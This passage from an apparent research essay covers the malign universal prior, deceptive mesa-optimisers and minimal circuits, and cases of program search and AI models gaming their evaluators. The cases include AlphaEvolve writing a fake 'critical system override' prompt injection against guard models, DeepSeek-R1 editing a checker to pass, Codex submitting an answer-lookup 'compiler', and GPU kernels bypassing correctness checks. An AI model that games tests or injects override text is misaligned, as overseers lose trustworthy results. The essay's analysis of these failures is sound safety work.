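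In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that some of its most influential programs contain agents who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller version, which starts from the fact that a universe can have a very short description. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes a few bytes to specify. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could cover the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and an instruction to print the state of one cell at regular intervals.

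The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that their world contributes to the universal prior. They could look for people in other universes who use the prior to make important decisions, and take control of the cells that a short program would most likely read. If the inhabitants made those cells match the data the users see, their predictions would gain weight. When an important decision came up, they could switch to whatever prediction served their own ends.

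An honest program would have to describe our universe and then pick out the one sensor whose readings we want to predict, which takes many bits. The inhabitants can save some of these bits by aiming only at places where someone uses the prior for something important. Xu guesses that ignoring users with unsuitable versions of the prior gains them a factor of a million to a billion, and that ignoring unimportant decisions gains another factor of a thousand. Together these would offset roughly 30 to 40 bits of extra program length.

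Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because the inhabitants decide on the betrayal themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. That seems right. Xu is less convincing on whether the rival civilisations would cancel each other out. Xu suggests that the simplest universe might dominate, or that 100 equally influential civilisations could each intervene 1% of the time, but both scenarios require a good deal of luck or coordination.

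The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. If they study a computable approximation that includes their own world, they have to simulate themselves. That simulation always runs slower than they do, so it reaches the moment they want to influence only after that moment has passed. One commenter answered that influence doesn't require a full simulation, just as an expert on a government panel can guess which signals of trustworthiness the officials look for without simulating the government. This answers the point about exact simulation, but guessing what officials look for is far easier than guessing which bits to send to an unknown civilisation.

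Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument, but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth now sees no obvious logical flaw in it, but thinks it relies on strong assumptions about the hostile universe, which must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have computation to spare, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

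Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the prior computable. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that this version behaves sensibly, because its total prediction error is at most that of any predictor within the limits, plus that predictor's length in bits. Another commenter replied that a cap on total error doesn't control when the errors happen. A predictor that gives the truth a one-in-a-thousand chance at one critical moment adds only about 10 bits to the total, so it could behave perfectly for years and still make one disastrously false prediction without exceeding the cap. However, time limits would usually rule out simulating a universe like ours. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, similarly notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that the argument relies on an uncomputable limit and that practical approximations "could still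 be completely fine".

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* describes a version of the argument that doesn't use Solomonoff's prior. In it, a powerful predictor advises humans on whether to go to war with aliens. The predictor reasons that it may be in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is more likely to share the aliens' values than the humans', which affects what it expects to see. This version needs no search over programs, but it does need a predictor that already thinks about simulations and other civilisations. Training a prover only on mathematics gives us no reason to expect it to think about either.

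### Optimisation daemons and the smallest circuit

The malign prior is an extreme case of what Yudkowsky called an optimisation daemon. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* defines it as an optimiser that arises inside a system under heavy optimisation pressure. In the standard example, natural selection selected for copying genes and produced humans, who now use contraception. The Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* page dates the Arbital article to about 2016 and explains that people later renamed the idea "mesa-optimisation".

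Christiano thought that daemons in Solomonoff's prior came from "too much compute", since the prior lets programs run without a time limit. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether they would disappear if one selected only for efficiency, and specifically whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem (the one with the fewest logic gates) can contain a daemon.

His intuition was that it can't. Suppose a circuit predicts someone's behaviour well because a hostile reasoner inside it repeatedly considers whether to predict well and each time decides that it should. Replacing that deliberation with a fixed "yes" would leave a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and can't later stop doing so, which means the original wasn't the smallest.

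This is hard to turn into a proof. The obvious proof would give a procedure for removing the daemon from any circuit that has one, but no efficient procedure could find the daemon if the circuit were scrambled cryptographically. A smaller circuit might exist even if no one had a practical way to construct it.

Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), under two assumptions. The first is that, for some family of tasks, the smallest circuit takes in data about a task, searches for a good policy and runs it. The second is that the policy it finds is deceptive on at least one of these tasks. Hubinger then combines the family into a single task that begins by selecting one of the originals. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it behaves deceptively whenever a task with a deceptive policy comes up. This is possible because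 only the circuit has to be minimal, not the policies it finds.

Commenters challenged the first assumption. One asked why an efficient circuit would learn a policy each time when it could have the best one built in. Hubinger replied that a table of built-in answers would be enormous. For finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, for instance, it is hard to imagine anything much better than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The critic accepted that a pure table would fail but still expected clever built-in shortcuts to beat learning. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception, so the same reasoning would work for any behaviour. In effect, Hubinger showed that the question about one task is equivalent to the one about a family of tasks.

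That leaves Christiano's question open. He didn't think it mattered much in itself, because realistic training strongly favours simplicity as well as speed, but he hoped answering it would produce useful concepts. Still, removing waste isn't obviously enough to remove daemons, which is slightly surprising.

### Running a program and reading a proof

Christiano worries about what happens when someone finds an algorithm that worked in the past and uses it in the future. A program that passed its tests is such an algorithm. People will run it on new inputs, and a hostile reasoner inside it could behave well on the tests and badly later. Bostrom describes the same danger in a search that returns an agent, and it applies in principle to the real program searches that began with simulated evolution.

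A proof receives no later inputs, so a change of circumstances can't make it start misbehaving. According to Arbital, one way to rule out daemons is to optimise something that is not "Turing-complete" (able to carry out any computation) and that lies in a space too restricted to contain them. A proof term that the kernel only checks meets the spirit of this condition, however long it is, because nobody gives it data about the world or acts on its decisions.

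But Levin's search for a proof is itself a search through programs. It runs the 300-bit solver and keeps only the proof that the solver prints. In theory, a program can only print bits, but on a real computer it could also try to exploit the hardware it runs on, as a commenter on Wyeth's post noted. The search would therefore need a secure sandbox even if its final output were harmless.

Modern provers don't search all programs, but training selects a policy from a vast range of possible networks, and developers then run that policy on many theorems. Christiano's question therefore applies to the policy, even when all its proofs are sound. The danger depends on what the network can represent and, as with Bostrom's planner, on what actions it can take.

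## Program search against tests, from simulated evolution to AlphaEvolve

Unlike Levin's search, which starts from nothing, practical program search starts with a program that already runs. It makes small changes to copies of that program, tests the copies and builds on those that score best. For decades the changes were random, but more recently language models have proposed them. In both periods, some programs have scored well on the tests without doing the task. The older cases therefore give a baseline for how much apparent cheating happens when nothing in the system could intend to cheat.

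### Ofria's organisms

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of computer evolution experiments that went in unexpected directions. One comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms were small programs that copied themselves. They could make their code run faster, and so copy themselves faster, by performing certain tasks.

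Ofria wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations, and gains in copying speed would have confused the results. So he had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

Copying rates held steady at first and then began to climb, which the test should have prevented. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked dead in the test but copied themselves faster than ever in the main population.

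He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time, so they could skip them by chance during the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

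### Test recognition without a model of the tester

Selection explains this behaviour in Ofria's organisms, which had no concept of an overseer. If a language model did the same thing, people would suspect it of hiding its abilities from its overseers.

Stopping on the fixed test inputs costs an organism little if those inputs are rare in normal life. It doesn't lead to deletion either, because the test removes only mutants that are faster than their parents. A mutation that causes the stop can therefore survive by luck. If a descendant later gains speed, it passes the test, while the same gain in any other family leads to deletion. Suppose that one organism in a million has both traits and multiplies 10% faster per generation than the rest. Its descendants will match the rest in number after about 145 generations, since 1.1^145 is about a million. (These numbers are invented.)

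The organism needs only the equivalent of "if the input is this, stop", and Ofria alone knew that the input meant a test. The second evasion didn't require distinguishing the test from normal life at all, because the organism skipped tasks at random. It also shows that blind selection can find a new way around a patched test, so a system doing this is weak evidence of intent.

An exploit can also be simpler than the intended solution. In another of the collected cases, researchers evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by alternating between eating and not eating.

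### GenProg's repairs

GenProg tries to fix faulty programs by evolving patches. It scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes (*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair*, 2020). The patches consist of code copied from elsewhere in the same program, so GenProg cannot devise an attack on its tests.

GenProg still found ways around its tests. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial on a faulty sorting program, in which the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. Another experiment compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, after which the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. In a third project, which limited each program's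 processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

Someone reading a log of the second case today would probably call it sabotage, but it required only that the program being tested had permission to delete files and that the evaluator treated a missing file as a perfect match.

Most failures were duller than these. The 2020 paper cites an analysis which found that almost all the repairs by GenProg and two similar tools were incorrect. According to *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), the vast majority avoided the bug by deleting functionality. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test and "correct" if it also has no hidden defects. They note that accepted patches could introduce security vulnerabilities or remove a program's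 core functions. A search with no agency can therefore do damage if people install what it finds.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random edits with a language model's suggestions. From the description in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), one round goes roughly like this:

1. A database holds earlier programs and their scores. The system picks one as the parent, along with some other good programs for reference.
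2. It writes a prompt containing the task, these programs, their scores and the rules for editing.
3. The language model reasons about the problem and returns edits, each of which names a piece of the parent's text and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through an evaluator, which is ordinary code that computes a score.
5. The new program enters the database, which ranks its contents again and drops some programs if it is full.

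The evaluator is usually a formal checker in this report's sense, though it returns a score instead of a yes or no. The language model's weights stay fixed during the run while the database grows, so anything the search "learns" about beating the evaluator stays in the programs and their comments.

A better proposer needs far fewer attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch used millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines, and larger language models didn't help it. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples to evolve files of up to hundreds of lines, and better models do help. The paper also reports that on one easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model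 never reached the most elaborate constructions.

In most of the mathematical experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object rather than write it down directly. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates. This search for better ways to search resembles the self-managing software in Bostrom's argument, except that the evolved program could not extend its own time limit and its score depended only on the object it found.

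### What it found in 67 problems

AlphaEvolve's first results included a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of the results, whereas the team needed a day or two.

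One of the improvements concerned how many points one can choose on a 64×64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search had reached 110, and its developers suspected 112 was possible but failed to find such a set in months of attempts. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with advice from the mathematicians about the likely symmetry of the answer.

AlphaEvolve's results on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are more relevant to how a checker shapes search. The prompt specified a construction that works on a square grid of any size n, but the evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but one such program performed erratically on other sizes. Although the language model had received the full instruction, programs were selected only by their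 score. This is the same mechanism as in GenProg, though calling it cheating here would be a stretch.

AlphaEvolve also found real exploits. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it found loopholes in the set-up, for example where the evaluator checked a condition like "positive everywhere" at only a limited number of points. A curve can pass such a check and still dip below zero between the points. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding such exploits. In one geometry problem, the verifier counted distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny error, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the points almost on top of one another.

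A search doesn't need awareness to exploit rounding errors or gaps between test points. These flaws affect the score, so a search that climbs the score will tend to run into them. Language models widen the range of possible tricks to include ones that random edits could hardly produce. For example, a user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, said that the system had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. DeepMind gave users a second AI to look for loopholes in the evaluator before a run, but exploits remained common.

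### Tricking the guards

In one experiment of the 67-problem study, the evolved programs could call language models. The task was a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about a particular door. The prizes behind the doors are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

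Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, which should have won $110 every time. It won only $83 on average, because the cheap models made mistakes on questions like "If I were to ask you whether the prize is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The proposing model identified this as the bottleneck in its notes. It first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $94.

Then it switched to prompt injection, writing text that gets a language model to drop its instructions. The plan in its notes was "we attack the framework of the simulation itself." A question that told the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98, and one that claimed a system error earned $103. A fake "critical system override" that suspended the guard's personality and ordered it to tell the truth earned the full $110.

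Here the searcher did use strategy. The model worked out why the score was low, knew that the guards were language models playing roles, and drew on general knowledge of how such models fail. Selection helped by keeping the wordings that scored highest, but random edits to English sentences seem unlikely to have produced a system override. The model also came close to situational awareness, since its notes describe the puzzle as a simulation that one can attack. But the notes are about the guards' situation and show no sign that the model was thinking about its own training or the people who would read the results.

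The guards make this evaluator unusual because a mechanical rule counted the winnings, but the answers came from learned models, which can be manipulated through wording. Programs did the same in a guessing game where they could question a language model that had access to a hidden mathematical function. The best programs found wordings that made it reveal the formula. Restricting its replies to "yes" and "no" stopped this.

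### Sakana AI's fast GPU programs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips (GPUs). Engineers call such a program a kernel, a term unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. The evaluator checks that a candidate's output matches that of a reference program, then times the candidate.

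Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Its report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, came with an archive of 30,615 programs, of which 17,481 were recorded as correct. Outsiders then failed to reproduce the speed-ups. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company conceded that some of the programs had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator.

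Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a similar exploit works. (KernelBench is the set of tasks that Sakana AI used.) The evaluator runs the reference program, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. The candidate program then allocates memory for its own output and gets the same region. If the candidate does nothing, the correct answer is still there, so the evaluator accepts it and measures a very fast run.

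A program that skips the work is about the simplest possible candidate, so a search can find this exploit without any insight into the evaluator. GenProg, for example, could have found it by deleting lines.

Sakana AI later published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its new system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times once Sakana removed the tasks with known flaws. Some of the cheating programs had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana also built a stricter benchmark that tests each program on varied inputs and starting conditions. Genuine speed-ups there reached about 2.5 times, so the search did find real improvements, but they were far smaller than the first announcement had claimed.

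Searching for the highest score is riskier than searching for a pass. If the search stops at the first candidate that passes, allowing more attempts doesn't make that candidate more likely to be an exploit. But if the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, it will return an exploit if it finds even one that outscores every legitimate program. For example, when programs are scored on speed, one that does nothing beats any that does the computation. A long enough search will almost certainly find such an exploit, even if it is very rare. So in this kind of search, more computation makes the final answer less trustworthy, even if the proposer never changes.

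### Cheating at Python puzzles without any search

Some models need very little search to find an exploit. Researchers used language models to invent hard Python puzzles, each asking for an answer that makes a checking function return "true". When they tested solvers on the puzzles, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did suspiciously well. They found that more than 10% of its apparent solutions exploited Python itself.

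One puzzle asked for a three-character string that appears more than eight times in the digits of 8^2888. A cheating solution returned the single character "8", wrapped in a custom string type whose length function always returns three. The AlphaEvolve user described nearly the same trick.

The researchers then ran about 80 open-weight models on 250 puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle. Most models hardly ever cheated, and 10 to 15 accounted for nearly all the exploits. In every family they compared, the version trained to reason at length cheated 2 to 22.8 times as often as the ordinary version, with a median of about 3.5. Microsoft's Phi-4 cheated 5 times in 2,500 attempts, while its two reasoning versions cheated 102 and 114 times.

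The comparison can't show whether longer reasoning caused the difference by giving a model more time to find a loophole. The reasoning versions had also been through extra training, often with verifiable rewards, which could have taught them to cheat.

No model that was weak at solving the puzzles cheated often, which is the opposite of what one would expect from GenProg. With only ten attempts and no selection between them, a model will probably find an exploit only if it is quite likely to write one, and that takes some skill. But some strong models, such as Qwen3-Coder-480B, cheated very rarely, so skill alone doesn't make a model cheat.

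The written reasoning shows that some of the exploits were deliberate. One puzzle required at least 5,000,000 paths through a network that had only 1,024. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that this was impossible, changed a global variable so that the checker would build a larger network with about 8.3 million paths, and solved that puzzle instead. In another trace, the same model called its plan a hack, noted that the problem didn't allow it, and went ahead. These exploits required understanding the checker, which was printed in the prompt, and planning how to change it, but they didn't require the model to know that it was an AI under test. A few traces from other models did mention being an AI assistant.

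### Evaluator exploits in 2026

Program search still produces accidental exploits like the earlier ones. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, to evolve rules for which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that keeps everything. The evolved programs had lost the line that cuts the selection down to the permitted size, so they kept everything, and the evaluator did not check how much they kept. After the researchers added that check, a later run still produced a second exploit, and they had to fall back on a program from almost 200 rounds earlier.

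In an evolutionary system, one such program can spoil the rest of the run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the program's inflated score means it is often chosen as a parent, so its descendants fill the database. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI read every candidate that passes the evaluator and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This seems sensible, but it replaces a mechanical verdict with an AI's judgment, which can also be fooled.

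*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more deliberate exploit. In the study, coding agents built large programs against visible tests, and the programs were then run on hidden tests. Asked to write a compiler for the language C, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same tree search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The language model came up with the table, but the search selected it over the real compiler simply because it passed more visible tests.

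*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that the share of cases in which the visible score improved without any real improvement rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. This is consistent with the effect of repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring program, but the measure also counts legitimate programs that overfit the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare in their experiments and that most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

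Selection on a score, however, evidently doesn't have to make a system more inclined to cheat. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote the software around their own language model, and versions were kept or dropped based on a numerical score. Later versions cheated less on GPU programming tasks, which the score didn't cover. The paper could not identify which rewrites were responsible, and the test had only 38 cases, so it is too early to rely on the effect.

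Developers of automated GPU programming now assume that candidate programs will use the known tricks. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents candidates from accessing the reference answer and scans their code for attempts to alter the timer or the evaluator. Its prompts also discourage cheating, but its designers don't rely on them for enforcement.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model it tested attempted to exploit the reward even in a hardened environment, and that some recognised they were in a sandboxed benchmark while doing so. Ofria's organisms never had this kind of situational awareness, but the finding doesn't establish that the models needed it to find the exploits.

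## AlphaProof, a specialised prover built on reinforcement learning and tree search

The evaluators in most program searches have gaps, and the searches often exploit them. Lean's kernel has far fewer gaps, so studying a Lean prover shows more clearly how heavy search affects the system doing it. The best case to study is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It only writes proofs in Lean, and its training took more than 200 chip-years.

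### The network

AlphaProof's policy is a 3-billion-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes as input the tactic state, a text listing of the proof's current assumptions and what remains to be proved. It outputs a few tactics to try next and a "value", an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

DeepMind first pretrained the network to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, in roughly 50 passes over the data. It removed all Lean code so that proofs of the test problems couldn't leak in. It then extracted about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a tactic state with the tactic a human author used there, and trained the network to imitate those human tactics.

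AlphaProof was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics from a broad web corpus, and that text must include a good deal about computers and at least something about people. It is therefore not the mathematics-only prover that people argued about online. The network probably acquired most of its information about the world during pretraining, because its later training consisted almost entirely of Lean.

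### Translating 80 million problems

AlphaProof's training method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but a prover needs many different statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean.

DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts supplied about 2,500 initial translations. To get more training data, the team had the model translate problems that already had a correct Lean version, then kept the translations that a low-compute version of AlphaProof could prove equivalent to it. The final translator correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems on the first try. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative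 translations of the same problem.

Wrong translations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 the main training used.

### How the tree search works

The search builds a tree of tactic states by repeating three steps, which together make one simulation:

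1. Starting from the theorem, it follows the highest-scoring tactics until it reaches a state it hasn't explored.
2. The network proposes six tactics for that state and Lean runs them. The search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same place.
3. The network estimates how many steps remain, and the search uses this estimate to update the scores along the path.

Leaving out one factor, the score of a tactic is

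0.99^(steps left − 1) + c × √(visits to all tactics here) / (visits to this tactic + 1).

The first term favours tactics that seem close to a finished proof, and the second favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has passed through a state 300 times, at which point c is about 0.09. Tactic A seems to leave 5 steps in the proof, and tactic B seems to leave 20. If B has had only 5 of the 300 visits, it scores 1.09 against 0.97 for A, so the search tries B again. If B has had 20 visits, it scores 0.90 and the search stays with A.

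The missing factor is the network's probability for the tactic, which multiplies the second term. According to the settings Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, AlphaProof raises this probability to the power 1/200, which turns even 1% into about 98%. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and the values it assigns to the results.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need a proof. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, which makes sense because proving the others doesn't prove the goal without it.

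### The AlphaZero training loop

In AlphaZero's loop, the network guides a search that finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict those moves and the outcome of the game, and the improved network guides a better search.

AlphaProof applies the same loop to proofs. A scheduler picks a statement, favouring those that AlphaProof has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. It decides at random whether the task is to prove or disprove the statement, and sets a budget of simulations that starts at 250 and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. The system discards failed attempts. When a search succeeds, the tactics in the proof become training examples for the policy, and the number of steps remaining at each point becomes a training example for the value estimate.

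AlphaProof is trained to imitate only its successful attempts, whereas GRPO also makes the tactics in failed attempts less likely. This training still had a large effect. By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30% of historical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more search. The network had learned much of what the system once had to find by searching.

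AlphaProof chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove a statement, and in a consistent system at least one of the two is always impossible. If it tried each of the 80 million statements once, it faced some 40 million or more tasks that it could solve only by exploiting a flaw in Lean or in DeepMind's software around it. Hubert and colleagues describe no such reward hacking, which is mildly reassuring about Lean, but they don't describe looking for it either. The obvious sign would be a statement with both a proof and a disproof, but the scheduler never retries a statement after a disproof, so a false disproof could easily have gone unnoticed.

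### Training on variants of one problem

When every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof has nothing to learn from. DeepMind addresses this with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains AlphaProof on variants of the problem.

Gemini writes the variants, guided by examples from a set of 791. A variant can be a special case, a generalisation, a lemma that might help or an analogous problem. Ordinary programs add more by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for others, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands of variants per problem. A copy of the trained network then trains on these variants and the original in the same AlphaZero loop, and stops once it proves the original.

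The result is a network that specialises in a single problem. Working on easier versions of a hard problem is a sound strategy, which Hubert and colleagues trace to the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*. But the designers chose the strategy and Gemini carries it out, so AlphaProof does not choose what it practises.

### What the computation bought

The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved at four levels of computation. The computation figures are averages per problem and exclude the original training.

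| Method and computation | Historical Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| TTRL, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| TTRL, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit TTRL with about 15 percentage points beyond what search achieved alone. That is the difference between the second and fourth rows, but the fourth row also used 1,000 times as much computation. From 2 minutes to 12 hours, search gained about 4 points on the Olympiad problems for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% with 500 TPU days, not far below the 58.3% achieved with TTRL. Search may well stop improving before then, and TTRL probably does solve some problems that search alone can't. Still, the table doesn't establish that TTRL was much better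 than searching for longer.

The gains were also uneven. Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the solve rate on Olympiad number theory from 38.6% to 75.7%, but on combinatorics only from 11.2% to 20.3%. This may be partly because the translator was much worse at combinatorics, which would have left AlphaProof with poorer training problems. Either way, the pattern doesn't look like general strategic reasoning, which should have helped in combinatorics too.

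AlphaProof's best-known result came at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem but only 7% for another. After two to three days of TTRL on each, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced as the first AI result at silver-medal level. They scored one point below gold and solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

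### What AlphaProof could observe and do

At each step, AlphaProof's network receives only the text of the current tactic state. Its input doesn't include the search tree, the remaining budget or how often it has failed on this statement. The network has no scratchpad. The nearest equivalent is a tactic such as `have`, which adds an intermediate claim to the state, making it part of the network's input at later steps.

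AlphaProof's only action is to propose a tactic, which is a line of Lean source code. This is slightly riskier than proposing an inert proof term, because Lean runs the tactic. DeepMind limited how long a tactic could run and how large its numbers could get, mainly to keep the system stable, but the paper doesn't discuss whether a tactic could reach files or a network connection.

DeepMind also added two private axioms to the environment, either of which would let AlphaProof "prove" anything. One closes any goal, so that Lean can check a tactic while other goals are still open. The other turns a proof that a statement is false into a proof of the statement, which is how the software switches from proving to disproving. Making the axioms private discouraged their use, and a final check with the standard version of Lean confirmed that each finished proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.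 Without that check, training could have reinforced a tactic that used one of the private axioms.

The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof branches, only the longest branch counts, which encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The length of a tactic doesn't affect the reward, which also encourages AlphaProof to pack as much as possible into each one. The published proofs show this packing. For example, AlphaProof proved a 2020 Olympiad inequality with two tactics. The first applies a standard theorem about averages, and the second hands the result to an automatic inequality solver with well-chosen hints. Several of the longer proofs contain lines that a mathematician would struggle to read.

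It is harder to see how this reward could select for the resource-seeking that Bostrom described. AlphaProof's one way to get more computation is to fail, because the scheduler then raises the budget for that statement. A system that optimised for its long-run success rate might fail on purpose, but AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts, so a failure gets no credit even when the larger budget later leads to a proof.

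### Planning within a proof and planning about the world

AlphaProof certainly plans, in that it tries out sequences of tactics, compares where they lead and returns to the better ones. It can do this because Lean is a perfect simulator of proofs and shows exactly which state follows each tactic. AlphaProof has no such simulator for the world outside Lean, and more search won't give it one.

Training can also improve planning within a proof. *REAP* (2026) describes an open prover of similar design, with a 1.7-billion-parameter network. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning made the prover better at organising a proof around useful intermediate results, taking substantial steps instead of repeated small adjustments. A mathematician would recognise this as strategy, but it only concerns which lemma to prove next.

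The planning I have described so far happens in the search program, which people wrote and can inspect. It would matter more if the network learned to plan internally, because nobody would have chosen what that planning covers.

### Look-ahead inside chess networks

The best evidence that a network can learn this comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in the style of AlphaZero, normally combines a network with a tree search, but the network can also choose a move by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network relies on rules of thumb or considers future moves when it plays without the search.

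They used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to judge without looking ahead. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board, so they could interfere with one square at a time. Interfering with the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

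The interference experiments matter most here because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. If disturbing the information changes the move, the network was using it.

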